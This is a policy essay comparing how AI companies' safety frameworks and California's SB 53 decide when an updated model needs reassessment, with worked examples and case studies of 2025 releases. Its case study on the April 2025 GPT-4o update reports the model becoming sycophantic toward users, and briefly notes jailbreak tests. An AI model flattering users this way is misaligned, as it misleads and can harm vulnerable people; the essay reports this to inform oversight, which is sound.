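*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by Stelling and colleagues, scored twelve companies on how firmly they commit to a schedule for evaluations. Anthropic scored 100% because it was the only company to specify both fixed time intervals and a change in computation. Naver scored 90% and Microsoft 75%. G42 (a technology company in Abu Dhabi) and Magic (a coding start-up) each scored 50%. Google DeepMind scored 10%, and OpenAI, Meta, Amazon, xAI, NVIDIA and Cohere scored zero.

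A company that scored zero may still retest its updated models. OpenAI and Amazon both had triggers for updated models but no regular schedule, and any company may test more than it promises. The scores are also dated. Anthropic earned its 100% for a policy that it replaced while the researchers were finishing their study, and Meta's zero is for its 2025 framework. In the same study, Stelling and colleagues also scored how companies account for post-training improvements when they assess capabilities, a criterion that bears more directly on updates. No company scored above 50%, and seven of the twelve scored 10% or less.

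If reports are due every six months, a company that gives its model a powerful new tool a week after one report may not have to publish another for almost six months. A time limit therefore works best with a trigger based on such changes.

### Measured capability

Google DeepMind conducts a risk assessment for the first external deployment of a new frontier model. Under version 3.0 of its framework, as METR quotes it, the company conducts another if a later version has "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". Staff look for these changes with evaluations, including automated benchmarks, which they may run after any round of pre-training or post-training. These evaluations can catch gains from methods that use little computation, and they take much less work than a full assessment.

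The passage does not define "material" or specify a baseline. Google DeepMind's reason for the rule is that a material change in capability may undermine the justification for accepting the model's risks. This suggests comparing an update with the model as last assessed, because the company set out its justification in that assessment. But staff who read only the phrase "increase in performance" could reasonably compare the update with the version it replaces.

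The commitment also expires when Google DeepMind retires the model or deploys a more capable one. Suppose it releases model A in January and the stronger model B in March, then improves A substantially in June for customers who prefer its price. Under the quoted wording, the company no longer has to reassess A. It might reply that A is still weaker than B, which it has already assessed, but that is a fair answer only if the two models have the same safeguards and similar users.

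Anthropic applies a similar comparison to models it releases between scheduled Risk Reports. When it publicly deploys a model that it determines is "significantly more capable than any of the models" in the latest report, it must publish a discussion, which can be in a system card, of how the new model changes that report's analysis. The models in that report remain the baseline until the next one, so several small gains could add up to meet the test.

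The natural reading of Anthropic's criterion is that a model has to beat the strongest one in the report. If a report covered a flagship model scoring 80 on some dangerous task and a cheap model scoring 50, then on that reading Anthropic could raise the cheap model to 78, a large change, without having to discuss it until the next scheduled report. This makes sense if the most capable model available sets the overall level of risk, but less so if the cheap model reaches different people or has weaker safeguards.

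Amazon commits to retesting deployed models before "any major updates that could meaningfully enhance underlying capabilities", according to METR. The word "could" is useful because it means Amazon has to test when it reasonably expects a gain, before anyone has proved one. But "major" and "underlying" narrow the commitment. An update has to look large in itself, which suggests comparing it with the version already in use, and new scaffolding might not count because it doesn't change the underlying model.

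Meta lists significant changes that "materially increase capabilities in preparedness-relevant domains" as grounds for a new report. Its examples include code execution tools, agent scaffolding, automated research workflows, and new kinds of input or output, such as vision, speech and robot control. These cover many of the changes that California's law leaves in doubt. But Meta sets a cumulative baseline only for computation, not for capability, although a gain in dangerous capability matters more than the computation behind it.

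G42 compares its models with other companies' models. It presumes, in a passage quoted by METR, that a model is below a capability threshold if it scores lower on relevant public benchmarks than an outside model that is definitely below that threshold. G42 can keep comparing updated versions with the same outside model, so small gains eventually close the gap in scores. The presumption depends on the benchmarks closely tracking the dangerous ability and on the outside developer having tested its model well.

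### Risk thresholds

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (2025), as quoted by METR, applies to any new or updated deployment with "a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold" whose risks an existing Safeguards Report doesn't address. Its examples include incremental updates and distilled models with unexpectedly significant gains in capability.

The threshold stays fixed as the model is updated, so if ten small updates would take a model past it, OpenAI should examine the model before the tenth, however small that update is. Requiring only a plausible chance of crossing it also gives the company a reason to examine the model before it is sure. But staff have to keep track of how close the model is to the threshold, even through updates that they don't fully assess.

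The test is less useful for changes that fall between thresholds. If an existing Safeguards Report still addresses the risks of the "High" threshold, a later version of the model could move from just above that threshold to just below the next one without the framework covering it.

Meta has some of the clearest thresholds, at least for hacking. It gives a model simple "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model must exploit a weakness to find hidden text, and allows ten attempts at each. If the model succeeds less than 75% of the time in every category, Meta rates the risk "moderate or lower". A model that reaches 75% in any category gets a provisional "high" rating, and Meta won't deploy it before finishing harder, more realistic tests. An update that raises a model's highest category score from 30% to 70% would therefore not trigger the harder tests, even though one that raises it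 from 74% to 76% would.

This works only if Meta runs the exercises on updated models, and another provision in the framework may excuse it from doing so. Under that provision, when a non-material modification makes a model more capable in an area of severe risk, Meta presumes that the new version has the same risk rating as the "underlying model", and its safeguards must be no weaker. Meta therefore accepts that a modification can make a model better at something dangerous and still be non-material. That is reasonable for a trivial gain in a model far below the threshold, but not for a small gain in a model just below it.

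Meta could also carry the presumption from one version to the next. If it presumes that version 2 has the same rating as version 1, it can use version 2 as the "underlying model" for version 3, and so on to version 10, without fully testing any of them. Crossing a risk threshold is a separate reason for a new report, but Meta can't act on a crossing it hasn't detected. The framework would be much safer if the presumption always referred to the last version Meta had tested, and lapsed when the total gain since then reached a stated margin.

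Magic promised to adopt a full system of dangerous-capability evaluations once its models exceeded 50% on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, and to do so before substantial further development or public release. This kind of threshold sets when serious testing should begin, but a company that has passed it needs another rule for later updates. xAI's framework also relies heavily on benchmark scores, but METR lists no commitment from xAI on the timing or frequency of evaluations. Without a rule about when to test, a company may not know which update crossed a threshold.

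### New ways to use a model

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also covers significant changes in how the company deploys an existing model, such as allowing customers to fine-tune it, releasing its weights or adding important features. In the text that METR quotes, such a change counts if it makes the existing report on capabilities or safeguards "no longer reasonably applicable". This is a last-assessment comparison, though OpenAI doesn't call it one. Staff have to check whether the old report still describes the product, so ten small features could together invalidate it.

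Meta has a comparable rule for updating its public reports. It promises a prompt update when changed circumstances, such as a major incident or a move from closed deployment to open weights, materially alter its previous risk assessment. This rule is broader than Meta's grounds for an entirely new report because it doesn't require any change to the model. It covers the release of unchanged weights for download, which California's law does not.

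Meta applies different criteria to a "controlled deployment", a trial release to a small, percentage-limited group of product users. It conducts a preliminary assessment before the trial if the model is reasonably likely to be more capable in an area of severe risk than models in earlier trials or releases. If the assessment shows materially more risk than earlier ones indicated, Meta adds safeguards before the trial begins. It publicly discloses the trial only later, in the report that accompanies a wider release.

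That order may cause difficulties in California, where making a model available to a third party normally counts as deployment. Meta could argue that its trials fall outside this definition because it runs them mainly to evaluate the model. That argument is stronger for a brief comparison of two versions than for a trial that lasts months. A trial limited to 1% of users could also reach ten million people if the product has a billion users. Meta promises a report only for "closed" and "open" releases, so the promise doesn't expressly cover a final version that the company gives to a few vetted outsiders either.

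Anthropic has a trigger for internal models that is based on use. Its Risk Reports must cover any model it deploys internally for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Within 30 days of determining that a model falls into this group, or otherwise poses significant extra risks, the company must publish a discussion of how the model affects the latest report. A model can therefore meet the use criterion without any change to its weights, if people stop supervising its work.

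Anthropic reports changes in safeguards less quickly. It commits either to keep its practices in line with its latest Risk Report or to track and report noteworthy deviations, generally in a later report. A company that weakened a filter in February might therefore disclose it in July. Anthropic also commits to make a strong attempt to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly increase risk. This promise is useful, but readers can't check it in the meantime.

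### Judgement

Every trigger described so far requires some judgement, but a few provisions depend almost entirely on it. Meta promises a preparedness report for each closed or open release, "including in the following circumstances, as appropriate", and then lists its triggers for new models, computation and capability. This could mean that Meta will report on every release of a frontier model and that the list only gives examples. It could also mean that a report is due only when a trigger on the list is met, and that "as appropriate" allows Meta to decide against one even then. Elsewhere the framework requires a new report for a modified model "only when the criteria" in the list apply, which supports the second reading.

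The last item on Meta's list is any other time the company deems appropriate, including in response to new regulatory requirements. This item can only add reports, so it does no harm. The two-word qualifier at the top of the list is more troubling because it could remove reports. Deleting it would make the promise much firmer without changing any of the criteria.

Optional testing creates a similar problem at OpenAI. OpenAI writes that it "may from time to time" run lighter tests at appropriate trigger points, such as the release of an updated model, to find out whether it needs more safeguards or an updated report. This would be an excellent rule if it were mandatory, because the tests would reveal unexpected changes. Under the current wording, OpenAI could skip the tests and then have no evidence that the report needed updating.

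Companies have respectable reasons to leave room for judgment in their criteria. Anthropic found that specific testing methods could become outdated as research developed, and a numerical trigger chosen in 2023 may not measure what matters in 2026. A company may also discover a danger that none of its written triggers cover. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy sensibly kept its numerical triggers and added discretion that could only lead to more testing: the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, could order a comprehensive assessment even if a model hadn't met the triggers.

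The people who exercise this discretion often decide on releases as well. At Meta, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk assign a model's risk rating and rule on its deployment. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve Risk Reports and make the final decision on the deployment plans that follow from them. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but Stelling and colleagues note that the company's leadership can decide without it and that the board can reverse a decision. When a model crosses a critical threshold at Amazon, evaluators report it to a group that includes the senior vice president for the model's development team.

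### California's question

OpenAI presents its *Frontier Governance Framework* as the document that SB 53 requires, but the framework contains no test for when a model is "substantially modified". Its main commitment on updated reports covers only models subject to the EU AI Act. For those, OpenAI adopts the EU Code's test of whether the basis for accepting the model's risks "has been materially undermined".

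OpenAI could argue that this is its criterion. It treats the EU's Model Report and California's transparency report as the same document, and it presumably offers most of its leading models in both places. The six-month check isn't expressly limited to European models either. But OpenAI could modify a model substantially without undermining any reason for thinking it safe, and the framework doesn't make clear whether it would then publish a report in California.

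OpenAI's Preparedness Framework says which updated deployments the company has to evaluate, but not clearly which ones it has to report on publicly. Stelling and colleagues quote its commitment to disclose information about deployment decisions "for major deployments", which leaves open whether an update counts as major. OpenAI could fix this by adding a sentence, such as a promise to publish a new report whenever an update makes the last one materially inaccurate.

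In announcing its Frontier Compliance Framework, Anthropic says the framework serves SB 53 and other regulation, while its *Responsible Scaling Policy* remains voluntary. Anthropic says the framework covers severe risks, capability tiers, safeguards, the protection of model weights and responses to incidents, but the announcement does not mention how the company identifies a substantial modification. Anthropic's proposal for a federal law would have developers update their system cards "if models are substantially modified", but the announcement does not define that phrase.

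Because of this separation, missing a Risk Report would break Anthropic's voluntary policy, but it would break the company's duty under SB 53 to follow its published framework only if the compliance framework contained the same promise. The schedule of Risk Reports, one of the best protections against accumulated changes, may therefore depend on Anthropic's willingness to keep it.

Meta comes closer to answering the question raised by California's SB 53. It defines "Frontier AI" as a "new or substantially modified" model of high capability and lists the changes that call for a report. According to its change log, it added these publication criteria in April 2026, three months after the law took effect. Meta commits to publishing "in a timely manner in connection with the deployment", but the law requires the report before or at deployment. A report published a week after deployment might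 therefore satisfy Meta's wording but would be late under the law.

### The criteria compared

The entries below for Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, Naver and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework are based on the versions that METR compared in December 2025. Their details on decision-making come from Stelling and colleagues. "Implied" means that the wording suggests a baseline but doesn't state it.

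| Company | Document and date | Trigger for an updated model | Baseline | Time limit | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | *Responsible Scaling Policy* 3.0, February 2026 (voluntary) | Public model "significantly more capable"; certain internal models | Models in the latest Risk Report | Risk Report every 3–6 months | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve reports |
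| Anthropic | Frontier Compliance Framework, written for SB 53 | Not given in the announcement | Not given in the announcement | Not given in the announcement | Not given in the announcement |
| OpenAI | *Frontier Governance Framework*, undated | Basis for accepting risk "materially undermined", for models under EU law | Justification for accepting the risk | Decision every 6 months on whether to update, with three exceptions | Not stated for report updates |
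| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework 2, April 2025 | Plausible chance of reaching an unaddressed threshold; changed deployment conditions | Capability thresholds and existing reports | None | Leadership, with advice from the Safety Advisory Group; board can reverse |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 3.0, September 2025 | Meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance | Not stated | None | Governance bodies that it does not name |
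| Meta | *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* 2, April 2026 | Substantial increase in computation; material gain in capability; risk threshold crossed; previous assessment materially altered | Cumulative computation at the last report; previous risk assessment; none stated for capability | None | Chief AI Officer and Director of Alignment and Risk |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | Frontier capabilities in a screening test | Capability levels (implied) | Screening at least every 6 months | Designated senior executives |
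| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | Major update that could meaningfully enhance underlying capabilities | Version in use (implied) | None | Senior leadership receives reports of crossed thresholds |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework | None listed | None listed | None listed | Not stated |
| Naver | AI Safety Framework | Sixfold increase in performance | Last evaluation (implied) | 3 months, as a goal | Board or its risk management committee |

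## How small changes add up to an unreported large one

A developer can follow its own criterion faithfully and still end up selling a model very different from the one in its last public report. The argument for this has three premises:

1. The developer compares each update only with the version just before it.
2. A change smaller than some fixed size needs no report.
3. Nothing else makes the developer reassess the model.

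If all three hold, the total unreported change can grow without limit, because the developer can always add another update of the permitted size. This also assumes that the updates keep changing the model in the same direction and don't shrink too quickly. Steps of 4 points, then 2, then 1 and so on would never add up to more than 8. The assumption is usually safe for capability, because developers are trying to make their models more capable.

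### Which rules break the argument

No law or framework described so far requires a developer to use the previous version as its baseline, though California's law allows it and Amazon's wording implies it. The EU Code and Anthropic's policy instead use the last report as the baseline, and Meta's framework does so only for computation.

The premise that small changes need no report is much harder to deny. Without a minimum size for reportable changes, a company would have to publish a new report each time it corrected a typo in a system prompt. Test scores also vary by chance, so a company that looked for any difference would always find one.

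Scheduled reassessments are the most reliable way to catch small changes that add up to a large one, because they don't depend on anyone noticing a change. Anthropic's Risk Reports and the EU's six-month check both serve this purpose, within limits. California's recurring duties don't, because a company can review its framework without testing any model, and the regular risk summaries it sends the state cover only internal use.

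The California Legislature wrote in the findings of *California SB 53* (2025) that safety will depend partly on developers taking care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks". A company that took this seriously would look at the total change in its model, because the total determines the risk. But the finding only states an aim and doesn't require anyone to reassess a model.

A new model launch also interrupts the series, but it does not help customers who stay on the old model while the company keeps updating it.

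The argument therefore applies only to a developer that uses the previous version as its baseline, has no schedule for reassessment, and has made no European commitment that covers the model. A smaller frontier developer in California could easily meet these conditions, since it doesn't have to publish a criterion. Among the large companies, Amazon comes closest, judging by its published framework, although other commitments may cover its models.

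### The two baselines

Suppose a developer must reassess a model when its score rises by at least T points. A previous-version comparison measures the rise from the version just before, while a last-assessment comparison measures it from the last version the developer fully assessed and reported.

Suppose T is 10 points, a model scored 30 in January on a test of a dangerous skill, and each of ten updates adds 4 points.

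| Update | Score | Gain on previous version | Gain on last assessed version | Last-assessment comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34 | 4 | 4 | No action |
| 2 | 38 | 4 | 8 | No action |
| 3 | 42 | 4 | 12 | Reassess |
| 4 | 46 | 4 | 4 | No action |
| 5 | 50 | 4 | 8 | No action |
| 6 | 54 | 4 | 12 | Reassess |
| 7 | 58 | 4 | 4 | No action |
| 8 | 62 | 4 | 8 | No action |
| 9 | 66 | 4 | 12 | Reassess |
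| 10 | 70 | 4 | 4 | No action |

The previous-version comparison never triggers a reassessment, although the model has gained 40 points. The last-assessment comparison triggers one at updates 3, 6 and 9. If the developer finishes each reassessment before release, nobody uses a version that is 10 or more points above the last assessed one. The previous-version comparison doesn't limit this gap, so ten updates of just under 10 points each would bring it to almost 100.

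Looking back to January won't make a company file too many reports, because each reassessment requires a gain of at least T points since the last assessment. With a 10-point threshold, a model that steadily gains 40 points can trigger at most four reassessments, whether the gain comes in ten updates or a thousand.

Increases in effective compute multiply from one release to the next. Suppose a company reassesses a model after a fourfold increase, as Anthropic used to, and each release uses 1.4 times the effective compute of the one before. Comparing each release only with its predecessor would never trigger a reassessment. Measured from the last assessment, the fourth release uses 3.8 times the compute and the fifth uses 5.4 times, so the fifth triggers one. Staff who added up the five 40% increases would get 200%, or three times the original, and wrongly conclude that they were still below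 the threshold.

How well the last-assessment comparison works depends on what the company counts as an assessment. If a short automated screen counts, and the company screens every update, the baseline moves every time and each update is compared only with the version before it. The comparison can also miss changes that cancel out. A model that gains 8 points and then loses 8 has the same score as in January, but it may have gained some skills and lost others.

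### Steps that look like noise

The example so far treats scores as exact, but real scores vary with the choice of questions and with chance in the model's answers. Suppose each score has a standard error of 3 points, meaning that chance typically moves it by about that much. The difference between two independent scores then has a standard error of √(3² + 3²), or 4.24 points. A 4-point step is only 0.94 of these standard errors, so it is hard to distinguish from no change. The 40-point total is 9.4 standard errors, which is too large to attribute to chance.

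By the usual convention, a difference counts as statistically significant if it exceeds about two standard errors, here 8.3 points. A true 4-point gain would exceed that threshold only about 16% of the time. So an honest evaluator could test a series of such updates, report "no significant change" for most of them, and describe the data accurately each time.

Failing to detect a difference doesn't show that two versions are equivalent. If the measured gain is 4 points, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −4 to 12, so the true change could be zero or large enough to require a report. To show that an update is below the 10-point reporting threshold, the developer needs an interval whose upper end is below 10. Halving the standard error of each score would achieve this, giving an interval from about 0 to 8, but takes roughly four times as much testing. Running both versions on the same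 questions can also narrow the interval, because some of the errors cancel.

More precise tests don't fix a bad baseline, however. Even if the developer could prove that each of ten updates added less than 10 points, the model would still have gained 40 points in total.

Noise occasionally works in the public's favour by triggering a reassessment. With these numbers, a true 4-point gain has about an 8% chance of measuring 10 or more, so over ten updates the comparison with the previous version has slightly better than even odds of triggering at least once by accident. I wouldn't count on this as a safeguard, and a company probably wouldn't let the result stand. Staff who see a surprising score usually run the test again, and the average of several runs will move closer to 4.

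### The scale of real releases

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The scale is arbitrary, with GPT-5 set at 150. The table gives the score and release date of each OpenAI model that beat the company's previous best.

| Release | Best new model | Index | Gain on previous best | Gain since GPT-5 |
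|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150.0 | – | – |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 150.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 154.7 | 4.2 | 4.7 |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | 155.9 | 1.1 | 5.9 |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 157.9 | 2.1 | 7.9 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.3 | 3.4 | 11.3 |

OpenAI released the ordinary GPT-5.2, which scored 153.8, on the same day as the Pro version. When each record-setting model is counted separately, no step was larger than 3.3 points. Yet the total rise of 11.3 points exceeds the 10.0-point rise from GPT-4, in March 2023, to o1-preview, OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024. Of those 10.0 points, 6.7 came in a single step, from GPT-4o to o1-preview.

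When Epoch AI launched the index, it estimated that 5 points roughly matched a doubling of METR's time horizon, the length of tasks (in human working time) that a model completes half the time. If that still held, 11.3 points would be a little over two doublings. The average gap between the best closed models and the best downloadable models has been 8 points since January 2026, according to Epoch AI.

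If a rule required reassessment after a 5-point gain, comparing each model with the previous version would have caught o1-preview but nothing in the table. Comparing each model with the last one assessed, starting from GPT-5, would have triggered reassessments in February and April 2026. Small score revisions can change these dates. Epoch AI's later edition, based on data from September 2026, gives GPT-5.2 Pro 155.1 instead of 154.7, which would move the first reassessment to December 2025. The uncertainty ranges of neighbouring models in the table also overlap, although those of GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 Pro do not.

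The later edition finds that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, a developer that released a model every six months would gain about 7 points per release, and one that released a model every month would gain about 1.2. If a 5-point gain over the previous version triggered reassessment, the first developer would reassess every release and the second would never reassess, although their models would be equally capable at the end of the year.

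The OpenAI series is evidence that small changes add up, but not that OpenAI evaded reassessment or disclosure. OpenAI sold each model under its own name, and the index doesn't record which models the company assessed or reported on. The index is also a broad average, not a measure of danger. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model can score low while being very capable in its own field. A model could become much better at designing pathogens without its average rising much.

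### Changes of different kinds

A developer may set separate triggers for capability, tools and access. Suppose it gives a model better tools, which make each misuse attempt 40% more likely to succeed. It then allows longer runs, so each user can make 40% more attempts, and opens the model to 40% more people. If each trigger requires a 50% increase, none is met. But if the three effects multiply, the expected number of successful attempts rises to about 2.7 times its former level.

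Real effects won't multiply so neatly. Most new users have no interest in causing harm, and better tools may make no difference to a task that depends on scarce materials. But some combinations are worse than multiplication suggests. Letting a model order laboratory supplies and letting it run for longer than five minutes are each harmless alone, but could be dangerous together. In a milder case, the changes in OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o looked beneficial individually but did damage together.

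Choosing the right baseline only partly solves this. A company could compare every capability score with January's and still miss the effect of wider access, which doesn't change the scores. Someone also has to check whether the reasons the company gave for thinking the system safe still hold for its current model, tools, limits and users, as under the EU Code's test.

### Small steps across a danger line

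Suppose the skill in the ten-update example becomes dangerous at a score of 45. Comparing each update with the last assessed version triggers a reassessment at update 3, when the model scores 42. Update 4 raises the score to 46. That is only 4 points above the version just assessed, so the developer needn't reassess until update 6 and releases updates 4 and 5 even though both score above 45.

The solution is to shrink the trigger as the model approaches the line. At update 3 the developer knew the model was only 3 points away, so the next trigger should have been 3 points at most. Because the standard error is 3 points, even that is too large, and a cautious developer would treat a model that scores 42 as if it might already have crossed the line.

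Small improvements can also have large practical effects. If a task has 20 steps and a model completes each one correctly 90% of the time, it finishes the whole task about 12% of the time. At 95% per step, it finishes about 36% of the time. A benchmark of single steps would show a gain of 5 points, while the completion rate for the whole task would roughly triple. This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the model can't recover from them, so the increase may be smaller on real tasks. Developers still have good reason to test complete tasks when they can.

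A previous-version comparison copes better with sudden jumps than with gradual growth, provided that the developer measures what the model can do.

### The heap

Testing can't reveal the exact point at which a model becomes "substantially modified", because the phrase is vague. Philosophers call this kind of problem the sorites paradox, after the Greek word for a heap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) traces it to Eubulides, a Greek philosopher of the 4th century BC. One grain of wheat isn't a heap, and adding a single grain never turns something that isn't a heap into one. Both premises seem true, but together they imply that a million grains aren't a heap.

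The paradox needs a series of cases in order, neighbours that barely differ, and a word that clearly applies at one end and clearly doesn't at the other. A year of model updates can supply all three. A compliance officer might correctly compare every version with January's and decide that version 4 isn't substantially modified. Version 5 hardly differs from version 4, so she feels bound to give the same answer, and she keeps giving it until December. The encyclopedia describes a similar "forced march", in which a speaker classifies one case after another and never finds a place to stop.

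Philosophers disagree about what is wrong with the argument. On the epistemic view, the word has a sharp boundary that nobody can locate, so one step in the argument is false. In Delia Graff Fara's version, the boundary also shifts with the speaker's interests, so it is never at the point the speaker is considering. Supervaluationists hold that the word's meaning leaves some cases open, and that a statement is true if it is true on every acceptable way of making the word precise.

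That last idea is useful to a regulator. If every sensible definition of "substantially modified" sets the line somewhere between 5 and 20 points, only gains in that range are open to dispute. A 2-point gain isn't substantial under any of these definitions. A 40-point gain is substantial under all of them, so a company can't defend its silence about one by calling the term vague.

Comparing each version with the previous one differs slightly from the paradox, because it needn't involve any mistake in reasoning. Version 5 really is much like version 4, and version 6 is much like version 5, but it doesn't follow that version 6 is much like version 1. The officer answers each question correctly, but the rule doesn't require her to assess the total change. She is more like the dieter who doesn't care about the difference that one chocolate will make, an example the encyclopedia takes from the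 philosopher Dorothy Edgington.

If a report is due whenever a model scores 10 points above the last assessed version, the officer knows what to do with every version she can measure, just as an election official can apply a voting age of 18. People don't acquire political judgement on their eighteenth birthday, and a model that has gained 9.9 points isn't meaningfully safer than one that has gained 10.1. The word "substantial" also remains as vague in ordinary speech as it was before. But the report is due even while people are still arguing about whether 10 was the right number or whether the test measures the right skill.

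### Splitting and drift

Two companies could have identical release histories for different reasons. One finishes a 12-point improvement, realises that it would require a report, and deliberately splits it into three releases of 4 points each. The other drifts to the same total by releasing improvements as its teams finish them, without anyone adding them up.

Gradual drift is probably much more common than deliberate splitting. Holding back finished work costs a company sales, and most engineers don't plan releases around a disclosure rule. Splitting an improvement across several releases also makes sense only if there is a definite threshold to stay under. A company whose criterion is "substantial", without a number, can more easily release the whole improvement at once and call it insubstantial. If a regulator set a numerical threshold but still compared each version only with the previous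 one, it would give companies a reason to split that hardly exists now.

In a middle case, staff who know that a 10-point gain means weeks of extra testing may trim an update to 9 points and save the rest for next month. No one has decided to deceive the public, and each choice looks like sensible project management.

Whether a company split an improvement deliberately matters for blame and punishment. Deliberate splitting could support a charge of bad faith, and a company that described the finished improvement as unrelated updates might be making a misleading statement about its compliance. To prove intent, an investigator would want to know whether the complete version existed before the first part was released and what staff wrote about the threshold, neither of which release notes will show.

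Whether a company avoids reassessment deliberately or by accident hardly matters for safety, because users get the same model. A rule against deliberate avoidance would catch only the deliberate case. Comparing each version with the last one assessed catches both, without anyone having to prove intent. Auditors similarly add up small errors in a company's accounts, whether or not anyone made them on purpose.

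## Releases that tested the line

Between March and August 2025, OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic each changed or released a model in a way that raised questions about how much a developer should test and publish. California's reporting duty did not apply until January 2026. By then, developers were releasing new versions every few weeks, and some of their system cards show which results they reused from an earlier model.

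### Changes in behaviour: GPT-4o and Grok

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic. Four days later, it began withdrawing the update. The changes included fresher data, better use of memory and a new reward signal based on users' ratings. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI had tested the combined model as well as its parts. Automated tests of maths, coding, conversation and personality generally gave good results, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. No pre-deployment test measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had staff researching related problems such as emotional reliance. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because the scores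 and the user trial were positive, and later admitted that "this was the wrong call".

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations. It also promised to treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence was only qualitative. One of the lessons it listed was "There's no such thing as a 'small' launch". Its standard tests before deployment address part of what went wrong in April. The *GPT-5 System Card Addendum*, which covers GPT-5.1, reports that they now include emotional reliance and conversations with users who show signs of delusion, psychosis or mania.

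OpenAI blamed a combination of changes, but the fault appeared in a single update and OpenAI could remove it by restoring the previous version, so this was not a case of slow drift. Comparing the update with either baseline would have revealed the problem if OpenAI had measured flattery. Flattery can harm vulnerable users, but it falls far short of California's definition of a catastrophic risk.

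Grok's extremist posts in July 2025 also came from a change that a capability test would probably have missed. The Grok team apologised afterwards and traced the posts to restored instructions rather than the underlying model. Nothing suggests that the model's computation or ability had increased, so a trigger based on either would not have applied. The EU Code's test is broader because it covers a model's tendencies and serious incidents, but an incident can trigger a new report only after it has happened.

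### GPT-4.1: "not a frontier model"

OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 without a system card. The model was more than a trivial revision, as it beat some of the company's existing models on programming tests. OpenAI also reported that paid graders preferred the websites it built to GPT-4o's 80% of the time. In TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025), a spokesperson said OpenAI would not publish a card because GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model.

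OpenAI therefore did not have to argue that the change was small, because a model outside the frontier category needed no card, however much it differed from its predecessor.

OpenAI published some results later. Briefly's *OpenAI brings its GPT-4.1 models to ChatGPT*, a summary of a TechCrunch article, reports that OpenAI promised to publish internal evaluations more often and launched a Safety Evaluations Hub around the time it added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT. The company's head of safety systems said that GPT-4.1's safety considerations were substantial but different from a frontier model's.

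GPT-4.1 scored 0.23 on StrongReject, an academic test of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals), worse than GPT-4o-mini and o3. But it scored 0.96 on jailbreak prompts collected from people, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4.1 and 4.1 mini to ChatGPT*. Both tests measure how often the model refuses, not how much it could help someone who got past the refusals.

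OpenAI's explanation would not be enough in California today. The state defines a frontier model by its training computation, so a model can qualify even if it is less capable than the company's best. OpenAI would have to show either that GPT-4.1 fell below the computation threshold or that it was neither new nor substantially modified. The second would be hard to argue for a model with a new name and large gains in programming.

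### Gemini 2.5 Pro: an "experimental" release

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, Google's term for a system card. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, described this as an apparent breach of promises Google had made to the US government and at international summits.

Google published its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on 16 April, about three weeks after the release. In it, Google said that it publishes a detailed technical report once per model family and would publish the next after the 2.5 series became generally available. Gülen's *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin* (2025) noted that Google publishes technical reports only for models it considers past the experimental stage and reserves some safety findings for a separate audit. Kahn and Nolan's *Google released safety risks report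 of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (2025) quoted an AI governance expert who called the card "meager" and "worrisome".

Google also changed the model's label. The April card called it "Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview". A later edition, Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview*, also covers a second version, dated 6 May, and calls the first one "Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental (03-25)". Google said it did this to distinguish the two clearly, which is reasonable. But if "experimental" status decides whether a report is due, a company shouldn't be able to assign that status after the release.

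The "experimental" label also mattered for Gemini 2.0 Pro. Google DeepMind's list, *Model cards*, has no card for the model because, according to a footnote, Google released it only as experimental.

In August 2025, British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of a breach of trust over the delayed report on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The company replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments and that outside testers, including the UK AI Security Institute, had checked the model (Fortune, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust*, 2025). The dispute was about when and how much Google should publish, and is not evidence that it released the model untested.

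California's law has no exception for experimental models, though a company could argue that such a model falls under the exclusion for access given mainly for development or evaluation. That argument would be weak for a model that anyone could use for ordinary work. Without the exclusion, the card would be due by deployment, and one published three weeks afterward would be late.

### Claude Opus 4.1: below the trigger, tested anyway

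Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025 and called it an incremental improvement on Claude Opus 4, which it had assessed fully in May. At the time, the company's triggers for reassessment were a fourfold rise in effective compute and six months of accumulated post-training. Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) states that the new model met neither, so "no further testing is necessary". Anthropic voluntarily ran automated tests and published the results in a 22-page document.

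The differences between Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 were mostly small. Opus 4.1 solved an average of 18.4 out of 42 hard programming problems, up from 16.6 for Opus 4, and scored 0.48, up from 0.47, on questions about novel biological engineering. It did slightly worse on one virology task and on several AI research tasks. In simulated conversations, it cooperated with extreme misuse about 25% less often.

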